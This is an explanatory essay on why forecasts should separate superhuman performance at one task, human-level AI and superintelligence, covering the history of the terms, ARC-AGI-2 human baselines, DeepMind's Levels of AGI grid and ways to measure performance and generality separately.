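# Human-level AI and superhuman AI: two different expectations, and why forecasts must keep them apart

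## Three predictions that sound like one

The sentence "AI will surpass humans by 2030" can express three different predictions. The first is that some system will do some task better than every human, which researchers call superhuman performance at that task. The second is human-level AI, a system about as good as a typical human at most tasks. "Surpass" is a loose but understandable word for this, since such a system will beat a typical person at many tasks. The third is superintelligence, a system better than all humans at nearly everything.

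The prediction that AI will be superhuman at some task by 2030 came true decades ago. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) remarks. Whether human-level AI exists is disputed as of autumn 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claims that artificial general intelligence may have arrived or become imminent with Astra, the model it released on September 3. The researchers quoted two weeks later in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree among themselves. Superintelligence remains a forecast.

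A superintelligence would meet any reasonable standard for human-level AI and would be superhuman at a great many tasks, so it cannot arrive before human-level AI, though the two could arrive together. But a superhuman score at one task is no evidence that a system has a typical person's range, and a system with that range would not necessarily outperform the best specialists.

### The basic terms

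Narrow AI works on one task or a small family of tasks, such as chess or translation. The contrasting term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, distinguishes the two by whether they can transfer what they learn: a narrow system performs well at the job it was trained for but cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere, whereas an AGI would learn new skills efficiently and carry knowledge from one setting to another. That definition doesn't specify a level of skill. In practice, most people who speak of AGI mean roughly the human level and some mean a much higher one, which is a large part of why different predictions get confused.

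Generality comes in degrees. Goertzel, the researcher who did the most to spread the term "AGI", concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). She argues that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly. If she is right, there is no single answer to whether a machine has reached "the" human level, and we can only compare machines with people task by task.

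The current argument centres on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. ChatGPT runs on one. These models are hard to classify as narrow or general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that next-word prediction is a special kind of task because doing it well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and a model that has mastered it can respond to an open-ended range of requests. He therefore counts even the early language models as general, although they were barely articulate. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) classes today's generative AI as narrow. Part of this disagreement seems to be over whether to count the tasks a system was trained on or the tasks it can do, and the second matters for forecasting.

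Superhuman means better than the best human at a named task. Yudkowsky's 2016 reference page *Superintelligent* makes finer distinctions within a single domain. A "par-human" system performs about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and a "strongly superhuman" one beats everybody by a significant margin. "Superhuman" therefore covers a wide range of skill, and we can't infer from even a strongly superhuman system's performance in one domain how skilled it is in others.

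Placing a system on such a scale requires measuring it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the human baseline is the score of some group of people on the same tasks. Whether a program has "surpassed humans" depends on which group was measured. Suppose that a program answers 80 of 100 legal questions correctly, that law students average 70, and that specialists in the field average 90. The program has then surpassed the students but not the specialists, so a headline about the result is incomplete without the baseline.

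The forecast median is the middle answer when forecasters' dates are put in order. If five people expect a milestone in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, even though only one of them expects it in or near that year. The median would not change if the most sceptical forecaster changed her answer from 2100 to "never". A median also applies only to the question the forecasters were asked. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane mention a survey, cited in a 2014 book, in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. A reader who wants a date for superintelligence needs a separate forecast of it, or an added assumption about how quickly it would follow human-level AI.

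### What would confirm each prediction

Superhuman performance at a single task is the easiest of the three predictions to confirm. The tester needs an agreed way of scoring the task and the best humans available as opponents. Chess had both, and IBM's Deep Blue largely settled the question for chess when it beat Garry Kasparov. Beating average players would not have been enough, because "superhuman" here means better than the best humans.

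A single contest cannot settle whether an AI is human-level. That requires testing it on a broad sample of tasks, preferably chosen before anyone knows which ones it does well, and comparing its scores with those of the kind of person named in the claim. The choice of tasks matters a good deal. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots went on struggling with objects, and common definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. A system could fully meet this later standard and still be unable to do physical tasks such as greasing a car.

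Mitchell also worries about the tests themselves. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do. Examiners assume this without testing it, but the assumption may not hold for a machine, which can reach the same score without those other abilities. Exam results are therefore weaker evidence for human-level AI than they look, and direct trials of the work in question are better, though the weakness of exams does not show that a given system falls short.

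People can also apply evidence to the wrong prediction. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is a fair objection to calling Astra a superintelligence but a weak one to calling it human-level AI, since a human-level system need not do anything that a capable person cannot. His other complaint, that the system lacks a creative spark, is relevant to human-level AI if creative work is among the tasks that count. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet to learn. He is judging how efficiently a system learns, and a system could learn inefficiently yet match a typical person at most tasks.

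Superintelligence is by far the hardest to confirm. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outclasses even the most capable people in nearly every field, and counts scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability among those fields. Confirming it would mean comparing the machine with the best people in each field. In some fields, specialists could check results they could not have produced themselves, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or a new engine runs. General wisdom has no such check, and the judges would be the people the machine supposedly exceeds. In a few domains, such as tic-tac-toe, a machine cannot surpass humans because people already play perfectly. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring only that a superintelligence play optimally in such cases.

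Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a collection of separate programs, each superhuman at its own task. A long list of superhuman results from different systems is therefore not yet evidence of one system that is superhuman at everything on the list.

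### Where the words came from

The strongest of the three expectations got its name in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Such a machine, by his definition, would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good). Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. A weaker prediction in 1965, that machines would surpass humans "at something difficult" by the century's end, would have been right, because Deep Blue defeated Kasparov at chess in 1997.

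The phrase "artificial general intelligence" also appeared in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It is the earliest use Goertzel knows of. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition combines two of the three expectations because he thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. A machine with human intelligence would not tire or lose concentration, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He also thought it realistic that AI would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human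 equivalence altogether.

In a paper written at about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated human-level AI as one milestone and superintelligence as a later one, and he considered separately how quickly the first would lead to the second. His terms were less precise than his argument, though. In the abstract, he makes a case for expecting "superhuman artificial intelligence" within the first third of the twenty-first century, using "superhuman" to mean better than humans in practically every field.

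Gubrud's paper did not popularize his phrase. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond" and needed a title less provocative than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; IBM gives 2007.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil called much the same idea "strong AI". Goertzel disliked that term because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was too disparaging a label for a chess program as strong as Deep Blue.

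The new name also served as a criticism of the field. According to Mitchell, researchers used it to call AI back to its original goal when projects like Deep Blue had drawn so much effort into single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's research look frivolous. People coined "AGI" to describe the breadth that a superhuman chess machine lacked.

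Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study group on the book, quotes its definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Without the requirement to cover "virtually all domains", a pocket calculator would qualify, as Wilks notes of a similar definition by Bostrom.

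Companies then adopted both terms, and the distinction between them blurred. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a higher bar than matching humans. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a military journal article on the US Marine Corps University website, treats the two as synonyms. Its definition begins with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

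The US government went furthest when President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the reason he gave at the signing: "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest." The order binds only the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Congress enacted in 2020, still stands, and that the President's science adviser has 60 days to propose a definition of the new term. Until then, agencies may have to use the term even for mail-sorting software, although Bostrom reserved it for an intellect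 beyond the best human minds.

### When the mixing matters

Confusing these expectations is sometimes harmless. If human-level AI turns into superintelligence within a few months, then a person who mistakes a forecast of one for a forecast of the other is wrong by only a few months, which is far less than the uncertainty in the forecast. If AI bypasses human equivalence, as Gubrud expected, the error is smaller still. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which is a good reason to doubt that progress would stop there, but we would still not know how long further progress would take. Some decisions do not depend on the distinction. For example, a chess federation that wants to prevent cheating only needs to know that programs beat people at chess.

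Confusing these predictions can also lead readers to overestimate or underestimate AI's likely effects. A reader who learns that a program outperforms every specialist at one task may conclude that most office work is about to disappear. Another may hear sound arguments that superintelligence is far off and stop worrying about human-level AI, which could disrupt the labour market without exceeding anyone's abilities.

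Whether mixing the expectations leads to a wrong belief depends largely on the gap, meaning the time between the first human-level general AI and the first superintelligence. If the gap is short, mixing them is often harmless. If it is ten or twenty years, a government that confuses the two may prepare for superintelligence when it should be preparing for human-level AI, or the reverse.

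## What counts as human-level

We can't measure the time between human-level and superhuman AI without knowing when it starts, and "human-level" can refer to several starting points. Suppose a program drafts contracts better than most people but worse than most lawyers, costs more than a lawyer, and needs a legal database to do it. Whether it is human-level depends on which humans we compare it with, which of a lawyer's tasks we count, how much we allow it to cost, and what time and tools each side gets. People often leave these choices unstated, so they can agree about what every system can do and still disagree about whether human-level AI exists.

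### The four choices

It matters which humans an AI is compared with, because people differ so much in ability at any given task. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists this variation as a core problem with the term. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends avoiding the phrase, and notes that if human-level meant best at everything, no human would have human-level intelligence. One reader replied that the phrase is shorthand for the median human, or perhaps the mean. Another counted anything from the 10th percentile of human ability upwards as human-level, so a program that beats many players of the board game Diplomacy but loses to the best would be human-level at Diplomacy.

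Even "the median human" is ambiguous, because it could mean the median adult or the median person who does the task for a living. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, so a program could beat that standard and still be useless to a hospital, where the median radiologist reads them well. For specialised work, a comparison with trained practitioners is usually more informative.

Choosing the tasks also means deciding how much of human behaviour a machine has to reproduce. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of waiters. If a few customers prefer human waiters, AI cannot entirely take over the job, but that would matter little, so "all economically useful skills" seems too strict a requirement. The required quality is also hard to define. Suppose that machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts much more cheaply. If this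 doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace all of us without ever being human-level. If it does count, we need a way to exclude the many existing machines whose products buyers prefer to handmade ones.

Cost is the easiest part of the definition to overlook. An AI that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense, but no employer would pay for it. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argues that "human-level at any cost" could plausibly arrive years before "human-level at human cost", and that people imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate names for them. AI Impacts thinks the any-cost version is the one that matters for how people will react to such a machine, and for whether it would use illicit means to acquire resources. The human-cost version matters for jobs and economic growth.

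The gap between the two would depend on the initial price and how quickly it falls. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If the cost kept falling fourfold a year, the ten-billion-dollar AI would cost about $150,000 a year after eight years. A system that started out only ten times as expensive as a person would cost the same as a person in less than two years.

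Comparisons between machines and humans depend on the time and tools each side gets. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, quoted in a reply to *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, specifies both. A machine and three humans sit the same two-hour exam with full internet access, but may not consult other people. The machine has to outscore at least two of the three humans. The person who quoted the question had a physics degree from a leading research university and doubted that they would pass, so this "human/machine parity" is well above what a typical person can do.

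Genewein and colleagues point out that the human standard also rises over time, because people can do more with better technology and education. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To avoid a moving standard, Genewein and colleagues tie AGI to roughly the median performance of today's humans.

### Three definitions compared

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Cost | Time and tools |
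|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", whom the system must outperform | Most economically valuable work | Unstated | Unstated, though the system must be "highly autonomous" |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median human today | Most cognitive tasks | Unstated | Unstated |
| AI Impacts, human-cost version | "A human", otherwise unspecified | Approximately everything a human can do | As cheap as a human | Usable in the same situations as a human |

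OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't specify which humans AGI must outperform at most economically valuable work, but the natural reading is competent workers, since trained or experienced people do most of that work. The charter also doesn't specify whether the work includes physical jobs such as plumbing. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody could assess whether a system meets the charter's definition, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. That seems too strong. A tester could sample from the jobs that exist in a given year, much as a statistician samples households to estimate unemployment, although the result would hold only for that year.

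OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A system that reasons better than most people on hard questions but is too unreliable to hold down a job could meet this description and fail the charter's. The term may now matter less to OpenAI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles that shift from a future AGI towards present concerns.

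The DeepMind definition is easier to meet. A system only has to match the median human rather than outperform workers, and only at cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with "Competent AGI", a level in an earlier DeepMind scale. If a system reasoned, wrote and planned about as well as an ordinary adult, but trained workers still beat it at most jobs, it would meet DeepMind's definition of AGI but not the charter's.

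AI Impacts' human-cost version covers the widest range of tasks, requiring the machine to be at least as good as a human at approximately everything a human can do. It is also the only one of the three with a price limit. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect DeepMind's milestone in 2028 and AI Impacts' in 2045, and a headline could truthfully report either date as her forecast for human-level AI.

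### The argument that "human-level" is already superhuman

On AI Impacts' definition, the first human-level AI would probably not resemble a person. Its argument, which Grace also makes, goes roughly as follows:

1. Machine skills develop at different rates. Grace observed in 2015 that a "human-level" AI built at that time would have been much better than people at arithmetic.
2. A machine is human-level only if it is at least as good as a human at every skill.
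3. So a machine becomes human-level when the slowest of its skills reaches the human standard.
4. By then its faster skills will have passed that standard and kept improving, so it will be much better than a human at many things.

AI Impacts concludes that such a machine may seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose there are ten skills, and a machine reaches the human standard in one more of them each year from 2021 to 2030. If human-level means every skill, the machine qualifies in 2030, when its other nine skills have had between one and nine years to improve further. If human-level means most skills, say six of the ten, it qualifies in 2026. At that point five skills are past the human standard and four are still below it, so calling the machine superhuman overall would be misleading.

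The argument therefore works much better for "every task" than for "most tasks". Genewein and colleagues, who use a "most tasks" definition, expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, but they infer this from current models, which already are. This supports a weaker conclusion than AI Impacts', because a machine that is superhuman on many tasks can still fail at others that any adult manages. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an online explainer, similarly says that before AI is at least human-level at everything, it will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks and weaker than people at others.

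Even for "every task", the last step requires more than uneven progress. The faster skills have to keep improving after they reach the human standard, and some can't. Spelling, for example, can't improve once every word is correct. The unevenness also has to be large. If all ten skills reached the standard within a month of one another, the machine would be barely better than a person at any of them. AI Impacts compares the machine with "a human", so a machine could pass that standard without beating the best human at the task.

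Much work requires several skills, and the weakest can limit the result. A machine that calculates instantly but chooses experiments no better than an average scientist will still spend months on bad ones. So the first machine to match humans at everything would be far better than people at many things, but it might not beat them by a clear margin at nearly everything, as a superintelligence must.

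AI Impacts considered a weaker definition on which human-level means "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It preferred not to use this definition because it is hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman by that measure. AI Impacts also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. This seems right, because an employer only needs a machine to have the skills that the job requires.

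### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%?

The ARC-AGI-2 test shows how much the choice of humans can matter even when the tasks are fixed. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. For example, one requires cropping a picture to a frame, resizing the coloured shapes and fitting them into holes of matching shape.

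Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for *ARC-AGI-2*. The participants came from varied occupations and worked alone at computers in a conference room. They were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The designers then limited the evaluation sets to puzzles that at least two people had solved.

At the test's launch, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs it, reported an average human score of 60% and a "human panel" score of 100%. The panel score means that at least two people solved each task, which was guaranteed by how the designers selected the tasks. It does not mean that anyone solved them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post criticising the leaderboard, points out that no individual is known to have scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems.

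The two scores are easy to reconcile. Suppose that ten people attempt a task and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998.

A panel like this would solve nearly every task, even though each member fails four in ten. The independence assumption is too simple because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the example shows that 100% is what the group solves between them and 60% is what a typical member solves alone.

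The average itself is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test items they attempted, including many that the designers later discarded, or 66% or 75% under other ways of counting. The forum post estimates from their chart that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each ranking task solved it, which implies an average of 53% or lower. The testing conditions may also have lowered the average. People had 90 minutes and were paid for each task they solved, so they earned more by skipping hard puzzles. The average person might have done better with more time and a reason to persist.

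Model scores rose past the human average within about nine months. In May 2025 the best model in the comparison by Chollet and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, scored 3.0%. By early February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, which passed the forum author's estimate of the human average but not ARC Prize's. Land (2026) then reported 72.9% in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, which passed both. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 84.6% the same month, and a score of 92.5% followed in July. AI had therefore reached human level on this test by February 2026 if "human-level" means matching the average test-taker, but even the July score falls short of the panel's 100%.

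These figures are not directly comparable. Land's entry was a solver built on existing models, which produced candidate answers using text, images and code and then had a judge model compare the reasoning behind them. The task sets also differ. The solver scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on a "semi-private" set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of some risk that the semi-private tasks have leaked, because testers send them to companies' models over the internet. The organisers keep a fully private set for their contest, where they also limit computing power. According to ARC Prize, the contest's winning entry in 2025 scored 24%, while the best verified commercial model at the time scored 37.6% on the leaderboard.

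The software that connects a model to a test, called the harness, can also change the score. In ARC-AGI-3, a later test, the test-taker has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning is not obviously the fairer comparison, though critics can reasonably ask whether the two settings make the test easier than its designers intended.

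Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on cost. Land's solver cost $38.99 per task, while ARC Prize put the human cost at $17 and thought $2 to $5 was closer to what people really need. The solver beat the average person but cost more than twice as much, so it was human-level only if cost is ignored. A cheaper setting of GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, less than a person, and scored 52.9%, close to the forum author's estimate of the human average.

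### Whether the term is empty

Some critics think the idea fails whichever humans we choose for comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that humans are not general in any meaningful way. They say evolution fitted us to the tasks that mattered for survival, and we mistake that range for generality because we can't perceive what lies outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers play far better than he does, so in their view he seems good only because other humans are bad at chess. If humans are specialists, then calling a machine "general" because it matches them is a contradiction.

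Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but most people who call humans general mean that a person can learn to cook, argue, drive and do accounts, which is true no matter how many other problems we can't solve.

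The objection weakens the term "general" more than the term "human-level". A machine can match people at what they do even if human abilities cover only a small part of all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field instead aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and to fill in where humans are incapable. This alternative also relies on a human standard. Testing for it would require specifying which humans to use for comparison, which tasks are important, and how long the machine may take to learn them.

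Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition. People differ by culture, education, stage of life and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or budget for comparing them. More generally, he argues that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and the resources allowed.

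His own mathematics suggests a repair. Majumdar defines a system's generality as its average score over tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)].

Here A is the system, τ is a task drawn from the distribution, Π is the score, and B is the budget, which covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. We can add a reference person H, who attempts the same tasks under comparable limits, and call the system human-level if G(A) is at least G(H). A test could support or refute this claim, because it specifies which humans, which tasks and what budget.

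A modest change in the mix of tasks can reverse even the repaired claim. Suppose a system scores 90 at coding and 30 at planning, and the reference person scores 60 at both. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the averages tie at 60. If coding makes up 60% of the tasks, the system wins by 66 to 60, and if it makes up 40%, the system loses by 54 to 60. Majumdar proves the stronger result that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can remove the property. Stating the mix makes the claim meaningful, but a reader whose own work has a different mix can't assume that the result applies to that work.

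A precise threshold may also be the wrong one to watch. In the discussion under *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, its author doubts that overtaking the median person would matter more than reaching the equivalent of an IQ of 95 or 126, since danger doesn't change abruptly at the 50th percentile. That is probably right about danger, which depends more on particular abilities than on an average. It is less convincing about jobs, because employers do compare machines with workers, and their choice changes near the point where a machine reaches human level at human cost.

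## Performance and generality are separate measurements

A system that is fairly good at everything can have the same average score as one that is brilliant at half the tasks and poor at the rest. Distinguishing them requires measuring both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with a stated group of people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do at a given level of performance. A system can improve on either measure without improving on the other, and a superintelligence would need to score very high on both.

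### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to report both measurements. It ranks systems by performance and sorts them into two columns, narrow and general. Narrow systems do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Below the five performance levels is a level 0 for tools that contain no AI, such as a calculator.

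| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
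| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

A system's percentile is the share of people it outperforms. From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English.

The chess engine Stockfish outplays every human but does nothing else, so it is superhuman and narrow. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues judge it better at this than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is far more general than either, but Morris and colleagues rated it only "Emerging" in 2023. They considered such chatbots competent at short essays and simple code but not yet at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. As of 2026,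 Genewein and colleagues still do not consider current models general enough to count as AGI.

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and some are debatable. They put Deep Blue at the 99th percentile even though it beat the world champion. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) count the same machine as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, a term they take from Bostrom. Morris and colleagues also rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should compare it with people who have learned to draw, and by that standard the rating looks generous.

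The grid is most useful for showing where people who disagree about AGI differ. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already general by 2023 corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI. That is a demanding reading of the charter, since a system could outperform typical workers while performing well below the 99th percentile. Two people who use these definitions can disagree about whether AGI exists while agreeing on the level each system has reached.

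### Degrees of generality

Two columns are too few for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that we need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they propose five degrees:

- **G.1:** one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. Their example is AlphaGo, which plays only Go.
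- **G.2:** a family of closely related tasks. They put Waymo's self-driving car here.
- **G.3:** several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are here.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** all human cognitive tasks in all domains.

This improves both ends of the scale. AlphaGo and a self-driving car would both be narrow on the original grid, although driving involves many more kinds of problem than Go. At the other end, the scale now distinguishes a chatbot that can handle several domains from a system that can handle most of them, and much of the dispute about human-level AI is about that difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score autonomy separately. They give the Waymo car a higher autonomy score than ChatGPT-3.5 but a lower generality score, so a more general system does not necessarily act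 with less supervision.

The weakness of the five degrees is that they rely on phrases like "operate successfully" without defining success. A chatbot that writes passable poems and code is at G.3 if passable work counts as success, but it may not get past G.1 if success means professional quality. Because a system can be very general by a low standard and narrow by a high one, a claim about generality needs a stated performance standard.

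DeepMind's later framework avoids the problem by reporting a capability profile, the list of scores before any averaging. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

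That sample is broader than the skilled adults used for comparison in the 2023 grid, so a system could get a higher percentile under the new framework without having improved. The framework is also still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Two systems with the same average

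Suppose testers score two systems on ten tasks by the percentage of skilled adults each system beats. System A beats all of them on five tasks and 10% on the other five. System B beats 55% on every task.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile | 55 | 55 |
| Minimum percentile | 10 | 55 |
| Tasks at or above the 50th percentile | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tasks at or above the 90th percentile | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
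| Tasks on which it beats every human | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A and B look identical by mean score. A's minimum score reflects its weak tasks but not its strong ones, since a system that scored 10 on every task would have the same minimum. If we count the tasks on which each system scores above a bar, B looks more general with the bar at the 50th percentile, but A looks more general with it at the 90th. A is the better choice for a buyer who needs one of its strong tasks, and B is better for one who needs all ten done adequately.

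We can recover all of these measures from one curve. Plot the share of tasks on which a system reaches each percentile from 0 to 100. The minimum is the point where the curve first drops below 100%, and the area under the curve is the mean:

A: 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5 = 55

B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 0 = 55.

Two AI systems can have the same average performance across a set of tasks even when their scores on individual tasks differ. A forecaster who publishes the full curve of performance across tasks therefore gives readers much more information than one who publishes only the mean.

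B is human-level at all ten tasks and superhuman at none, but a person with that profile would be unusual. If people's abilities at the tasks were independent, only 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, of people would be at or below B's level on every task, so nearly everyone would beat B at something. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so the true share at or below B's level on every task would be higher, though still below 55%. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of their human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it does not mean the system matches half of the people on all ten at once.

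On the 2023 grid, B is a Competent AGI. A is no higher than Emerging, because Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as its minimum performance over "most" tasks, and A does well on only five of the ten. If "most" means more than half, raising A's score on one weak task from 10 to 100 would move it from Emerging AGI to artificial superintelligence, although about 90% of skilled adults would still beat it at each of the other four weak tasks.

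Morris and colleagues would presumably reject that result. They expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and decline to set a figure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, criticizes the grid because it does not fully specify how percentiles relate to levels and has no settled procedure for revising the levels or the tests. Until someone sets the required share, a forecast that AI will reach a given level on the general side of the grid is incomplete.

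Measured profiles look more like A's than B's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted human psychological tests to score AI in ten equally weighted domains, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57%, close to the average of both imaginary systems. It earned the full ten points in mathematics and in reading and writing, nine in general knowledge, four in visual processing, and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Domain scores are capped at ten points, so we cannot tell from full marks in mathematics whether GPT-5 was proficient or superhuman.

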